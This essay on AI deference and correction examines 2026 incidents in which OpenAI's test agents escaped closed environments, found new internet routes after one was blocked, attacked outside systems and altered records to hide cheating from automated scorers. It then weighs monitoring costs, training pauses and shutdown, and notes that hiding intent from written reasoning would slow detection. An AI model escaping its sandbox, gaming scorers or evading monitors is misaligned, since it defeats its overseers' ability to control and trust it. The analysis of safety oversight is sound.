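These incidents don't show how an agent with ideal goal-level deference would behave. OpenAI's agents had permission to solve test problems in a closed environment, but they went far outside it. When OpenAI closed one route to the internet in early July, the agents found another within days. Some also tried to alter records to hide their cheating from the automated scorer. An agent that understood these barriers as its principal's wishes and respected them would not have done any of this.

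An ideal agent would also make the first step easier. Soares and colleagues describe a corrigible agent that tends to report broken safety measures. If the first agent to find a way out of the test environment had told OpenAI, the company might not have needed a monitor to discover it weeks later. The 2026 delays are therefore evidence about how much time a company loses when deference is imperfect.

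The agents were trying to pass a test and don't seem to have been aiming to do harm. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and 198 of the test's 898 problems may have been impossible, since no model had ever solved them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another. If an agent had given up and said it was stuck, its overseers would have been warned without any extra checking.

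The test conditions also made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full hacking ability. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI gave them the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents use. This result is preliminary and comes from the developer, but it suggests that the shop's agent would be much less likely to break out than the agents in the test.

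In other ways, the evidence may make correction look easier than it will be. OpenAI found that the models stated their attempts at deception in their written reasoning, which monitors can read, and that they mostly tried to fool automated scorers rather than people. A model that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning would take longer to catch.

The incidents also provide little evidence about changing an agent's goals, because OpenAI dealt with the July agents by shutting them down. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model that was mainly responsible and the models derived from it. Shutdown was the safe choice, but the company gave up whatever it had hoped to learn from that model. OpenAI would have lost less if it had been able to give the model a new aim and trust the model to adopt it.

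### What the pauses cost

Developers also stopped work on their own models in 2026 to make them safer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the first of OpenAI's pauses. The company had halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the models it meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to the August post, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart to August 28. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

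Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI also held back a finished product. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

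| Interruption | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Over when or soon after OpenAI announced it on August 18 |
| OpenAI: largest planned training run | At least 10 days | Restarted on August 28 |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks | Described on August 31 |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on October 1 |
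| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Past the planned date in October | OpenAI still named it as held back on November 18 |

OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, or 7% of a year's training time. But both fell within about three months, and if OpenAI kept pausing at that rate, it would lose about 27% of its training time. A project that needed nine months of training would then take a little over a year.

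These figures are rough and could be too high or too low. Some training continued during the pauses, so OpenAI didn't lose all of those 25 days. But on August 18, many jobs involving its new Astra models were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and the company says the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has not published a dollar amount.

During OpenAI's September pause, its rivals Anthropic and Google continued to launch models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon (9to5Google, 2026, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*). Both companies must have done most of the training earlier, so the launches don't show that they gained from the pause. Any loss to OpenAI would be more likely to appear in the models it releases months later. Its August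 pause didn't prevent it from starting to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (AFP, 2026, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*).

OpenAI lost training time in September, but it used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the outside. If the company had kept training, a less cooperative model might have found these flaws first.

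### Does correction bring the delay back?

A critic could argue that goal-level deference, which was supposed to let an AI work without waiting for people, brings back the burden of approval in another form. OpenAI pays for constant monitoring, keeps staff on call day and night, and has twice stopped its most important training. It has removed live internet access from frontier training, so its models practise on stored copies of web pages. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI explains that it wants a structured argument for safety before any such training continues. It concedes in its November post that its requirements slow down releases.

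Monitoring is the largest regular overhead for which OpenAI has given a figure. It takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so a rival that skipped it could do about 20% more of that work with the same computers. That overhead is above the 10% Christiano thought society could probably cope with, but well below the doubling he considered possible.

However, monitoring gets cheaper as computing does, while approval doesn't. If the shop's job needs $50 of computing, monitoring at the same rate adds $10. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, monitoring adds $1, but approving all 600 actions still adds $75 in labour. With monitoring, only false alarms and difficult decisions take up people's time.

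Approving every action would be impractical at a developer's scale. To investigate the July attack, OpenAI used automated systems to examine millions of records of its models at work. A person who spent one minute on each record would need about eight working years per million records, and a single record can contain many actions. The 25 days of pauses and the 20% overhead are small compared with that workload.

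Approving each action might not have prevented the July attack. An agent that can break out of its test environment may also be able to bypass an approval gate, so a company that approved every action would still need secure systems and monitors. OpenAI found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it tested, but Auto-review is automated approval, which adds little delay.

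Of these costs, only the extra time and computing that a developer spends to keep its models open to correction should count against goal-level deference. A developer that wanted its AI to defer to nobody would still have reasons to keep it from attacking other companies, including lawsuits like California's, and its customers wouldn't want an agent that cheats when a task is hard. The published figures don't separate what developers spend on keeping models open to correction from what they spend on ordinary security.

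For most work, monitoring and occasional pauses therefore seem far less burdensome than approving every action. They are a poor substitute for approval when the first wrong action does most of the damage, as when an agent publishes private data. Even stopping the agent within 35 seconds would be too late, so the owner would still want to approve such actions beforehand, as the rule for when to ask implies.

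How much a pause hurts a developer also depends on how close its rivals are. Losing 25 days would erase a two-week lead but not a six-month one. A closer race makes it more tempting to treat an ambiguous alert as a false alarm and let the work continue.
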